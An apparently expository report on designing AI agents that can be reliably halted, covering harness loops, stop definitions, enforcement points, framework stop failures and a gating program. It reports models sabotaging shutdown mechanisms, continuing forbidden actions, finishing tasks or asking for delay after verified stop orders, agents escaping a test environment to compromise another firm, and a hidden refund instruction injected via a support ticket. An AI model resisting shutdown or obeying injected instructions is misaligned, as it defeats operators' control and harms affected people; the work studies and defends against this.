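# Designing AI agents that can be halted: authorisation, scope, memory, logging and commit controls

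## The parts of an AI agent and the engineering of stopping

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it proposes. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The harness uses some of that text to edit files, send e-mails or move money. The people in charge of an agent will sometimes need to stop it quickly, perhaps because it is paying the wrong supplier or because someone has tampered with its instructions. Whether it stops when they tell it to depends largely on how the designers built the harness.

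Lawmakers have begun to ask for ways to stop AI systems, mostly without settling how a stop should work. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again. Halting an agent means, roughly, bringing it to a state in which it can cause no new effects outside itself, whatever its model outputs. A stop mechanism could act on any of several parts of the agent.

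### The agent loop

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is everything other than the model, including configuration. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains that the harness matters so much because a system without a loop answers only once, and a system without an interface to tools cannot change anything around it.

Take an invented company whose agent handles supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, updates the supplier's record in the company's database, sends a payment through the bank's programming interface and e-mails a confirmation. One round of its loop goes like this:

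1. The harness builds the input. It combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the history of the task so far and the text of the next invoice.
2. The harness sends the input to an inference service, meaning the computers that run the model. These often belong to another company. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex: a command-line program sends web requests to a separate service.
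3. The model returns its output, which may contain a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. Here the request might name the payment tool, an account number and an amount.
4. The harness runs the call. It attaches stored credentials, in this case the key that the bank issued to the company, and contacts the bank.
5. The harness adds the bank's reply to the history and goes back to step 1.

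If the model's output contains no tool call, the task is over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own agent software the same way, and *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) shows the control flow in a few lines of code.

A single user request can set off many rounds of this loop. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns a final answer. Harnesses also differ in how many calls they allow at once. The one in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* allows only one tool call per model response, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. The invoice agent, by contrast, runs up to four calls at once and starts a payment every five seconds, or twelve a minute. If a clerk spots a forged account number and takes three minutes to reach the system's operator, the agent will start thirty-six more payments in that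 time.

In this design, the model's output normally ends the task. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) leaves its loop when the model gives an answer instead of another action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) adds a cap on the number of rounds and an approval check before a tool runs, so its harness also has some control. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists "when execution may stop" among the things a harness decides. This is true of a cap but less true of the default ending, where the harness merely waits for output without a tool call.

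The most important point in the loop is between steps 3 and 4, when the payment exists only as text. As Perez puts it, a model asked to send an e-mail only emits a request, and whether the e-mail is sent depends on the program that holds the account. This is also a reason to keep the bank key out of the model's input. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends injecting credentials at the boundary of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the tools run) and never exposing them to the model.

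### What can keep running

Stopping one part of this arrangement does not stop the rest.

- The inference service may finish an answer after the harness has crashed. Little comes of it, since no program is left to carry the answer out.
- The harness can go on after someone has cut off the model. It still holds the credentials and any tool calls it has already received. *What makes a harness a harness* also lists, among the ordinary components, retry logic that can eventually switch to a different model. In a harness built that way, cutting off the model could look like a routine fault and bring in a replacement.
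- Calls in flight have already left. If the harness dies before the bank replies, the payment may well go through while the company's own records show nothing.
- Queued jobs need neither the model nor the loop. A payment that the agent scheduled for Friday sits with a scheduler, or at the bank, and goes out on Friday.
- Sub-agents are further agents that the main agent starts for a part of the work, such as chasing missing tax numbers. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* has separate commands to spawn them, list them, wait for them and terminate them. Ending the parent therefore need not end the children, unless a programmer has written code that does it.
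- Saved state can bring a run back. Codex keeps its conversations in a database, according to a blog post, *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (2026), and they survive a restart of the program. Killing the process may only pause the work.
- Outside services carry on with what the agent has sent them. A mail server keeps trying to deliver the confirmation, and a supplier who has read it ships the goods.

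Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant. The running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can release them, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

### Four older ways to stop a machine

Engineers have worked on stopping machines for well over a century, and most proposals for AI agents borrow from four of their ideas.

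The emergency stop is the red button on a lathe or at the foot of an escalator. One push shuts the machine off as fast as possible, even if that damages it, and designers make the button simple enough for someone in a panic to use. They assume that the danger ends when the machine stops moving, and that somebody will notice the danger and press the button. Perez recounts a case from February 2026 in which an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man, and riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without touching the marked button; he died ten days later.

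An interlock acts earlier and does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. It keeps a machine from running until a condition is met, so a press will not close while its guard is open. This assumes that the dangerous motion can only happen through the part the interlock controls. An interlock is also more reliable if workers do not tamper with it, and accident records contain many cases in which they did.

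A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when it breaks down. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A fail-safe needs a safe state that lasts without anyone or anything maintaining it. Perez gives the example of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where in July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope with too few hand brakes set, so the air brakes had to help hold it. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine feeding the air brakes, the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions that followed killed forty-seven people.

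A dead man's switch lets the machine run only while the operator keeps doing something, such as holding down a handle. Walk-behind mowers sold in the United States since 1982 have one, and the blades must stop within three seconds of release. The designers assume that this action means a person is in control. That assumption failed at Waterfall, near Sydney, in 2003, when a train driver had a heart attack, his slumped body kept the pedal down, and the train crashed. Many modern trains also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver does not respond.

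All four devices also assume that one party controls the equipment through which the machine can do harm, and that the device sits on that equipment. This is obviously true of a lathe. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which presents a benchmark for AI kill switches, makes the related point that in industrial control, the ability to halt a process belongs to the environment in which the process runs, not to the process itself. A factory owner owns that whole environment, but the invoice company owns only part of the environment in which its agent runs. The bank owns the payment system, other firms run the mail servers and perhaps the inference service, and the suppliers have their own computers.

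An agent breaks this assumption of a single controlled environment, which makes all four devices less effective. Cutting power to the harness leaves the bank's systems running. An interlock can block a payment only before it is sent. No equivalent of gravity returns a queued transfer to the company's account when the company's systems fail. A dead man's switch stops only what its designers connected to it, which probably does not include the bank's queue.

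Railways came closest to the same difficulty, since stopping one train endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk at least three quarters of a mile back down the line, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges to warn the next driver. That rule book bound everyone concerned, but no such book covers agents, and an episode in July 2026 suggests what can happen without one. According to Perez, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it at its own end, but it did not know where the intrusion came from and could not halt the agents themselves. OpenAI could have halted them, but it did not learn that its agents were responsible until it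 traced the intrusion four days later.

### The claim that architecture decides

A growing group of researchers thinks that training models to stop when told is the wrong place to put the emphasis. Nowaczyk argues that "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property", and summarises the division of labour as "models propose, architectures dispose". His definition of reliability includes bounded sequences of actions and a way for humans to override the system, as well as correct answers. In his example, an agent diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. If any check on a proposed action fails, a supervisor component takes what he calls a safe-halt path, in which it sends no command to the vehicle, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a human. He wants designers to include such controls in the first diagram rather than add them after the first incident. The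 chapter is a survey of designs, though, and reports no experiment comparing a good architecture with a good model.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, make the same case for control specifically. They distinguish systems that are "safer in expectation" from systems that are "controllable by design", meaning systems that reliably yield when someone with authority halts, overrides, redirects or constrains them. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks, each with a safety or control condition to respect, and gave them to an agent built on the OpenClaw harness and GPT-5.2. The agent continued along the forbidden path in 63% of cases. Adding publicly available safety skills lowered this to 58%, and a framework that selects skills automatically lowered it to 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another route. Li and colleagues conclude that agents tend to treat control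 signals as conversational preferences.

The tasks began as jailbreak and other adversarial prompts, so the 63% rate should not be expected in ordinary use. More importantly, the agent received the control condition as part of the task text. The experiment is therefore a fair test of stop orders written into the model's input, which do badly. It does not show that a separate control layer, through which every tool call would have to pass, works. Li and colleagues sketch such a layer but did not build one for the test, and they do not claim that a complete solution exists.

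Other experiments that Perez collects support the same conclusion. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models and saw some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which ranks above the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios the figure for resisting shutdown was only about 16%. A stop that relies on the model's judgement can also fail by triggering when it shouldn't. In one documented case an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

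According to Perez, the agent can still be stopped because output that resists a shutdown does nothing until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, and revoking a credential or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

Yet Perez rejects the broader claim. He sees stopping as fundamentally a sociotechnical and legal problem, because someone must have the authority to order a halt, grounds for ordering it and a duty to keep the means of halting in place. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to treat control as a property of the whole system of people, institutions and machines. Accidents in such a system can come from badly controlled interactions as well as from a single broken component.

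The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of those. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop for physical harms and agentic systems. Machine coding of incident reports is rough evidence, but it suggests that what agents in particular most often lack is the engineering needed to stop them.

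The system's architecture can plausibly prevent the invoice agent from starting another payment after the company has ordered it to stop, because every payment has to pass through software the company controls. It cannot make the bank return a payment that has already gone through, and the clerk would still need instructions on whom to call.

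## What a deterministic halt is

A halt is deterministic when it follows a stop order within a stated time and does not depend on the model's cooperation. To write this as a condition, let t be the moment of the stop order, E a stated set of effects and L a stated limit on the delay. Then, for every sequence of outputs that the model could produce, and for every effect e in E that results from it,

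start(e) ≤ t + L

In words, nothing in E begins more than L after the order, and this holds until an authorised person restarts the agent. For the invoice agent, E might contain bank payments and changes to supplier records, and L might be ten seconds. A company's claim that it can halt its agent means little unless the company can name E and L.

### The terms of the definition

The choice of E matters. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built a system that contains faults as they spread between agents, and tested it on a smart-home service whose assistant answers questions and switches a desk lamp. They put a corrupted entry in the device schedule, which the assistant read and kept in its memory. With no containment, an average of 13 faulty lamp commands per run went out after the alarm. When the system revoked only the assistant's permission to send device commands, none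 went out, and an unrelated automation agent kept working. But the halt did not cover answers to users, which were outside the protected set, and about 33 tainted answers per run still reached people, almost the same number as with no containment.

The start of an effect also needs a definition. For a payment, the natural moment is when the request leaves the last component that could still refuse it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) similarly counts an effect from the point after which the tool cannot take it back. A test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) shows why this matters. Joshi's harness had passed tests of its rule that no tool starts and no request goes to the model after it accepts a stop. Joshi then pressed Ctrl-C during a thirty-second command. In all three tries, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and finished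 its side effect. This changed something outside the harness without breaking the rule, because no tool had started after the stop.

The word "deterministic" describes the halt, not the model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to different tool calls on different days. The definition still holds because its condition covers every possible output. Suppose every payment request has to pass through a small program that checks a stored flag before contacting the bank. Once an operator has set the flag, the program refuses every request, even one with a forged approval, because nothing in a request can change the flag. This assumes that no payment can bypass the program, that nothing the agent does can alter the flag, and that the program works.

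Making the model deterministic wouldn't help. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would pay the same forged invoice every time. The stop functions of agent frameworks belong to the software around the model, so Khan could test them with no model attached.

That software does have to behave predictably, which takes care. Joshi compares two ways of checking for a stop. Checking once per round of the harness's loop adds little work, but a tool can start between checks. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this. Even so, one of the stop tests on Joshi's harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

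### Operations that resemble a halt

People use the word "stop" for several operations that leave the invoice agent, or the systems around it, able to cause further effects.

| Operation | What happens | What can still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to propose a payment | The model proposes the same payment in the next round |
| Pause | The harness suspends its loop but keeps its state and keys | Calls in flight finish, and the run can resume with the same fault |
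| Cancellation | One program asks another to drop a request | The other program has already finished, or cannot stop |
| Timeout | The caller stops waiting for an answer | The payment goes through and the company's records miss it |
| Process termination | The operating system ends the harness | Scheduled payments go out, and another program may restart the harness |
| Credential revocation | The bank stops accepting the agent's key | Payments that the bank has already accepted go out, and tools with other keys keep working |
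| Rollback | Someone restores an earlier copy of the data | The records look clean, the money is still gone and the agent may still be running |

Credential revocation comes closest. It meets the condition if E contains only bank payments and the bank acts on the revocation within a known time and has nothing queued. More often, a designer will have to combine several of these operations.

Cancellation is probably the easiest to mistake for a halt. The Model Context Protocol is one standard way of connecting agents to tools. Under its *Cancellation* (2026) rules, a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop work on the request, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or cannot cancel the request. The notice may also arrive too late. The protocol's Ruby software kit never forcibly ends a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking for the notice itself.

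If a payment request is cancelled after the money has moved, one of these rules can cause the company to lose the bank's confirmation, which it needs. After a cancellation, the server should not send a response and the client should ignore any that arrives. The same applies after a timeout, since the client should then cancel the request and stop waiting.

### Where the time goes

Between the first wrong payment and the last one, four stretches of time pass:

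- Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring program notices the fault.
- Decision lasts until someone with the authority to do so gives the stop order.
- Propagation lasts from the order until it takes effect at every component that can start an effect.
- Completion lasts until the calls in flight have finished.

The definition counts time from when the halt order is given, after detection and decision. Halt latency is the time the order takes to propagate, and L is the limit that a designer sets on it.

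Suppose the order takes 35 seconds to reach the part of the invoice agent's harness that sends payments. At one payment every five seconds, seven more begin in that time. Up to four others were already on their way to the bank when the order came. The number of payments that can still complete after the order is therefore at most

35 / 5 + 4 = 7 + 4 = 11

If four calls are always running and a new one starts every five seconds, each call takes about twenty seconds, and the last payment completes about 55 seconds after the stop order. A harness that checked for a stop before every payment, and received the order within a second, could start at most one more payment. The number of payments completed after the order would fall from eleven to at most five.

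Now suppose that nobody notices the fault for thirty minutes. The agent starts about 360 payments in that time and another 36 while the clerk is trying to reach the operator, which makes 396 before the order to halt. A halt with no delay would have prevented only the seven payments that start after the order.

The company can bound propagation by design, because it chose the programs and connections that carry the order. For completion, it can bound the number of unfinished calls, but how long they take depends partly on the bank. A harness that allows two calls at a time never leaves more than two unfinished.

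Detection and decision have no such bound. A program that compares account numbers with earlier invoices may catch a forged invoice within seconds, but a slightly inflated price could go unnoticed until the annual audit. Designers can speed up detection of the faults they have thought of, but they can't give a maximum time that holds for every fault. To limit decision time, they would have to guarantee that someone answers the phone. An hourly limit on payments would reduce the 396 whether or not anyone had noticed the fault, but it restricts the task and is not a halt.

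In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home tests, a later alarm left fewer faulty commands to prevent. If the alarm came before the assistant had read the bad schedule, all 20 faulty lamp commands in a run could still be prevented. Seven had typically been sent by the time an alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant began work, which left 13.

Zhan and colleagues' measurements also suggest caution in stating L. In pilot runs, 99% of control commands took effect within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, so they planned for 400 milliseconds. In the main runs, the same measure reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. Nor is a 99% figure a bound, since one command in a hundred can take longer. The most precise version of their system therefore keeps its temporary holds in place until every site has confirmed that the block is active, and they recorded no leaks after that confirmation.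 This prevents the holds from being lifted too early but doesn't limit how long confirmation takes. A network can delay a message indefinitely, so a firm L requires components that stop by themselves when they receive no messages, for instance because their permission has expired.

### Stop categories and the safe state

An agent that can cause no new effects may still have left a mess behind, with some payments half recorded and others of unknown outcome. Machine builders have a vocabulary for this problem. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's robot arms:

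- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest in a controlled way and leaves power on.

The American standard NFPA 79 has the same three stop categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric explains that a risk assessment and the machine's function determine which ones it needs. Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as possible. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor maker wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 may be used in the event of danger, and category 2 only for changes of operating mode.

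For an agent, the equivalent of power is the keys and connections that let it affect other systems. A category 0 stop of the invoice agent simultaneously revokes the bank key and kills the harness. The bank may already have paid a supplier whose record still reads "unpaid", so the agent may pay that supplier again after a restart. A category 1 stop immediately refuses new payments, gives the harness a minute to collect and record the bank's responses to the four calls in flight, and then revokes the key. A category 2 stop leaves the key in place and the loop ready to continue, so it is a pause.

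Ordinary code with a time limit must do the cleanup in a category 1 stop. If the model did it, the halt would again depend on the model's output. The entries this code writes are also effects, so a designer must either exclude them from E or make L long enough to cover them.

wenglor's restriction on category 2 carries over well. If the operator suspects that a thief has tampered with the agent's instructions, the agent should not keep the company's bank key while people investigate.

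The EU's AI Act requires that the stop bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, the law leaves open what counts as one. For an agent, it can mean a condition of the agent and of the systems it touches in which stopping causes no further harm. The invoice agent has reached such a state when:

- no running program can start a payment on the agent's behalf;
- every payment that left has a recorded outcome or a clear mark that the outcome is unknown;
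- a person has a list of the unknown outcomes and of any payments still in a queue;
- all of this stays true without anyone maintaining it.

Joshi recommends a wording for the mark, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which the model would read if the run resumed.

Switching everything off is sometimes the wrong safe state. In the smart-home tests, stopping the faulty agent's whole team protected the lamp, but it also shut down the assistant people were using. If the invoice agent also paid wages, a halt on payday would leave staff unpaid, so the safe state would have to include another way to pay them.

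### Asking an agent to stop

All of this assumes that software outside the model carries out the order. The easier alternative is to tell the agent to stop and rely on it to comply. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how well this works mid-task.

The agent connected to a server to check its health. It had to report disk usage, memory, load and the busiest processes, and then write a summary. Its only tool ran read-only commands. After the agent's first or second command, Munirathinam's software delivered a halt notice telling it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice came either at the end of a command's output, where the server itself could have put it, or as a message in the conversation. Each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, was run ten times with each method. Munirathinam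 later repeated the command-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Channel | Model | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

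In the first two rows, the agents ran about 2.5 further commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. Those that had noticed the halt tended to finish the job and write the summary before mentioning, sometimes apologetically, that they had been asked to stop. The agents completed every control run, where there was no halt notice, so Gemini wasn't just finishing early. GPT-4o-mini does obey some notices. In a separate experiment, it withdrew in all 20 runs when a notice at login told agents to stay out of the server.

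Munirathinam then compared asking models to stop with enforcing the stop in code. A small program in the harness scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. Across six models on a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a notice and never triggered in 60 runs without one. When the same models received the notice without this program, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) and carried out 195 further actions. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28 stops. As Munirathinam says, the 120 out of 120 result follows from the program's construction, so the trial confirms only that the code works. One weakness of the design is that the program can detect the notice only when a tool returns a result, so its propagation time is as long as the slowest tool call.

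The samples are small, and the health check has only four steps. Munirathinam also concedes that an agent isn't quite defying a halt if it runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt, but two more commands from the invoice agent could be two more payments.

The models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The comparison with enforcement did include the newer Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in at most five of its 20 runs when it was asked to stop without enforcement.

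More recent models did better in a larger study. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and tested how seven models responded, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The agents' instructions named a trusted operator and gave a way to check the request's digital signature. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%, while the worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. The improvement over Munirathinam's rates isn't due only to newer models, because these agents were also told in advance how to stop and whom to trust.

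Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench went from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some wariness is reasonable, since a stop request can be a trick. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests in files and query results that the agents read, and the agents should have kept working when they saw them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests and Fable 5 for one. A signature helps an agent tell genuine requests from fake ones, but the agent doesn't always stop even when the request is genuine. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

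A compliance rate near 100% would not show that the halt is deterministic, though it would still be worth having. An agent that stops willingly can leave its work in order and explain where it got to, and the operator will rarely need anything harsher. Four of the seven models complied in all of their 3,000 tests on the developers' sessions. That record would be compatible with a true failure rate of one in a thousand even if the tests had been independent, and they weren't, because they came from only fifty sessions. Biyani and colleagues also note that an output announcing termination does not prove that the process has shut down permanently. They did not test whether an agent would try to keep the operator from ordering a stop.

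Companies will also tend to order a stop when something has gone wrong, for example when a forged invoice has added new instructions to the model's input. Compliance rates from agents doing ordinary coding work are weak evidence of whether an agent would stop in that situation.

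## Where a stop order takes effect

A company that cannot count on the model to obey a stop order has to send the order to an enforcement point, another component that actions must pass through and that can refuse them. The invoice agent can have up to six: its harness, the inference service that runs the model, an optional tool gateway, the credentials, the host (the computer on which the harness and its tools run) and the network. The tool gateway is a separate program that receives every tool call from the harness and forwards only those it permits.

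| Enforcement point | What a stop there prevents | What keeps running | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | New rounds of the loop and new tool calls | Tool calls that have already started, scheduled payments, sub-agents in other processes | The company, within the limits of the framework it builds on |
| Inference service | New model output | The harness, its keys and any tool calls it has already received | Usually the model's provider |
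| Tool gateway | Every effect that passes through it | The model and the harness, and any tool that bypasses the gateway | The company |
| Credentials | Actions that need the revoked key | Payments the bank has already accepted, and tools with other keys | The issuer, here the bank |
| Host | All programs on that computer, or chosen operations such as outgoing connections | Everything on other computers, including the bank's queue | The company or its cloud provider |
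| Network | New connections to the outside | Local work, such as changes to files on the same computer | The company or its cloud provider |

A stop order is more effective when it is enforced close to the effect it is meant to prevent. Suppose the model has just requested four payments in one answer. If the inference service then refuses further requests, the harness still holds those four payments and will send them. A stop enforced at a gateway would block all four, even if the model kept writing.

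A gateway cannot block a tool that a programmer connected directly to the bank and forgot about. Cutting the network would block it, but would also prevent the company from receiving the bank's replies about payments in progress, which a category 1 stop requires.

The company also can't operate all six points itself. Only the bank can make its systems reject the agent's key, so the halt latency there depends on how fast the bank acts. If the payroll department uses the same key, revoking it also stops wage payments. A company that rents its model has a similar problem with the inference service, although it can keep some control by routing its requests to the provider through its own program.

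### The stop functions of agent frameworks

Most developers will probably start with the harness, because they build it from a framework that already includes stop functions. These let a developer pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. Khan tested six open-source frameworks to see whether effects actually cease when these functions report a stop, and found failures in all six.

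Khan's standard is what an operator would naturally assume:

- While a run waits for approval, none of the effects that need approval happens.
- An effect that a person has rejected never happens.
- When a run resumes, no effect happens a second time.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, the run causes no further effects.

No vendor promises all of this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the functions' names, practical guides and documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the execution of the graph (the whole workflow) and uses e-mails and other tool calls as examples. Khan therefore claims that the functions deliver less than operators expect, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which failures are bugs.

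Five of the frameworks run on Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan chose them to cover four ways of scheduling work, so that a failure they shared could not be explained by one programmer's mistake.

Each test is the smallest workflow that could show a particular failure. An ordinary function stands in for the payment and adds a line to a log when it runs. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, triggered the pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout, and then checked the log. The tests used no model because one would only have added random variation.

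| Failure | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | One branch of a step waits for approval while another branch makes its payment | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
| Rejection after the effect | The clerk rejects a payment that has already gone out | The same five |
| Double execution | A payment made before the pause goes out again when the run resumes | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
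| Orphan | The framework reports a cancellation, and the payment goes out afterwards | All six |
| Zombie | The framework reports a timeout, and the payment goes out afterwards | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step that could leak. Rejection after an action has taken effect follows directly from the sibling leak, and Khan does not count it as a separate mechanism.

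The failures depend on details that an operator never sees. In Python, three frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly when its code could be interrupted, but the same tool finished its work when it ran on a separate thread. In JavaScript, even interruptible code kept running. Timeouts varied more. OpenAI's framework sensibly rejects a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late work has taken effect, so the caller waits past the deadline and the timeout prevents nothing. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. At least one framework avoids each failure except the leak and the orphan, so the other failures are avoidable.

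A faster human response would not close the sibling leak, because in every leaking test the second branch finished its work before the framework returned control to any program that could have passed on a decision. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to measure where the leak ends. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval pause happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path. A LangGraph developer can therefore make each payment wait for approval by placing it after its own approval on the same path.

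How often a real agent leaks depends on how often its model makes several requests at once. Khan ran four models 300 times each through LangGraph, on three tasks chosen because they provoke such requests. An effect leaked during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The workflow put the approval and the action on parallel branches, so every run in which the model combined its requests leaked, as Khan's account of the mechanism predicts. The figures therefore measure how often these models combined requests on the selected tasks, not how often deployed agents leak.

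On an independent benchmark of retail and airline customer service, two models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 relevant batches combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup, as the earlier tests had. But GPT-4o requested several changes together in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The invoice agent handles up to four calls at a time, and its work looks more like these five tasks.

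An attacker can also produce the combination on purpose. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o followed the instruction in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 runs where a model followed the instruction, the refund went out during the approval pause.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Khan found thirteen public reports of related failures across three projects, including a run that started over when resumed and a handler that ran to completion after it was cancelled. None describes an action taking effect while a person was still deciding about it. Khan points out that operators may not notice when this happens, which is plausible but means that nobody knows how common it is.

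### A gate outside the harness

Khan argues that if branches can run at the same time and a pause suspends only its own branch, a designer must give up the parallelism, accept the leak, or make every effect wait for a verdict from a component that the step's scheduler does not control. A framework could include such a component, but Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that a company can use the same gate with any framework without waiting for each one's maintainers.

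SoundGate is a tool gateway with a short list of rules. Before a tool acts, a few lines of code wrapped around it submit the effect to the gate. The submission gives the run it belongs to, a key that identifies the effect, and whether it needs approval. The gate then checks in this order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an effect with the same run and key, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
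3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and the tool acts.

The gate checks for cancellation first so that nothing else can override it. When an operator cancels a run, the gate also drops any effects it is holding for that run, so a late approval releases nothing. A forgotten thread may keep computing after the cancellation, but the gate refuses its payment request. A branch that is only reading a database continues, because the gate holds individual effects and doesn't freeze the run.

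The duplicate check works only if a retried payment keeps its key, which it does when the key is named after the invoice number. If the framework creates a new key for each attempt, the gate won't detect the repeat and the company may pay twice.

In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked the failures that each framework had shown and let approved effects through. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, nor did any of the 400 runs with the hidden refund instruction. Agents also completed episodes of the customer-service benchmark without the gate refusing any legitimate change. The gate added about a millisecond to each change, which is negligible for an agent that starts a payment every five seconds. It handled about 12,000 submissions a second while saving its decisions to disk so that a crash would not erase them.

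Khan also checked the gate's logic mathematically. The proofs cover a model of the gate, which Khan then compared with the running program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. This work was worth doing even for such a small program, because randomised testing had already found a sequence of requests that released the same effect twice. Model checking also found that the gate could record a late rejection for an effect it had already released.

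Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so an outside replication would strengthen the evidence. SoundGate cannot recall a payment it has released, and it does not help a caller stuck waiting for a slow tool. A gate is still needed even if a more robust scheduler replaces the framework's own. Khan tried Temporal, which records completed steps so that they survive a crash. It prevented double execution, but a payment on a parallel branch still went out while approval was pending. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee against this.

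The gate must also fail closed, meaning that tools must not act when they can't reach it. Khan tested this by killing the gate mid-session. The next submission failed and the tool did nothing. After a restart, the gate still recognised an effect it had released before the crash.

### Using the host and the network to close gaps

SoundGate works only if tools submit their effects to it. If a programmer forgets to wrap the payment tool, payments go through unchecked and without an error message. A code scanner catches some missing wrappers, but it can't inspect third-party software.

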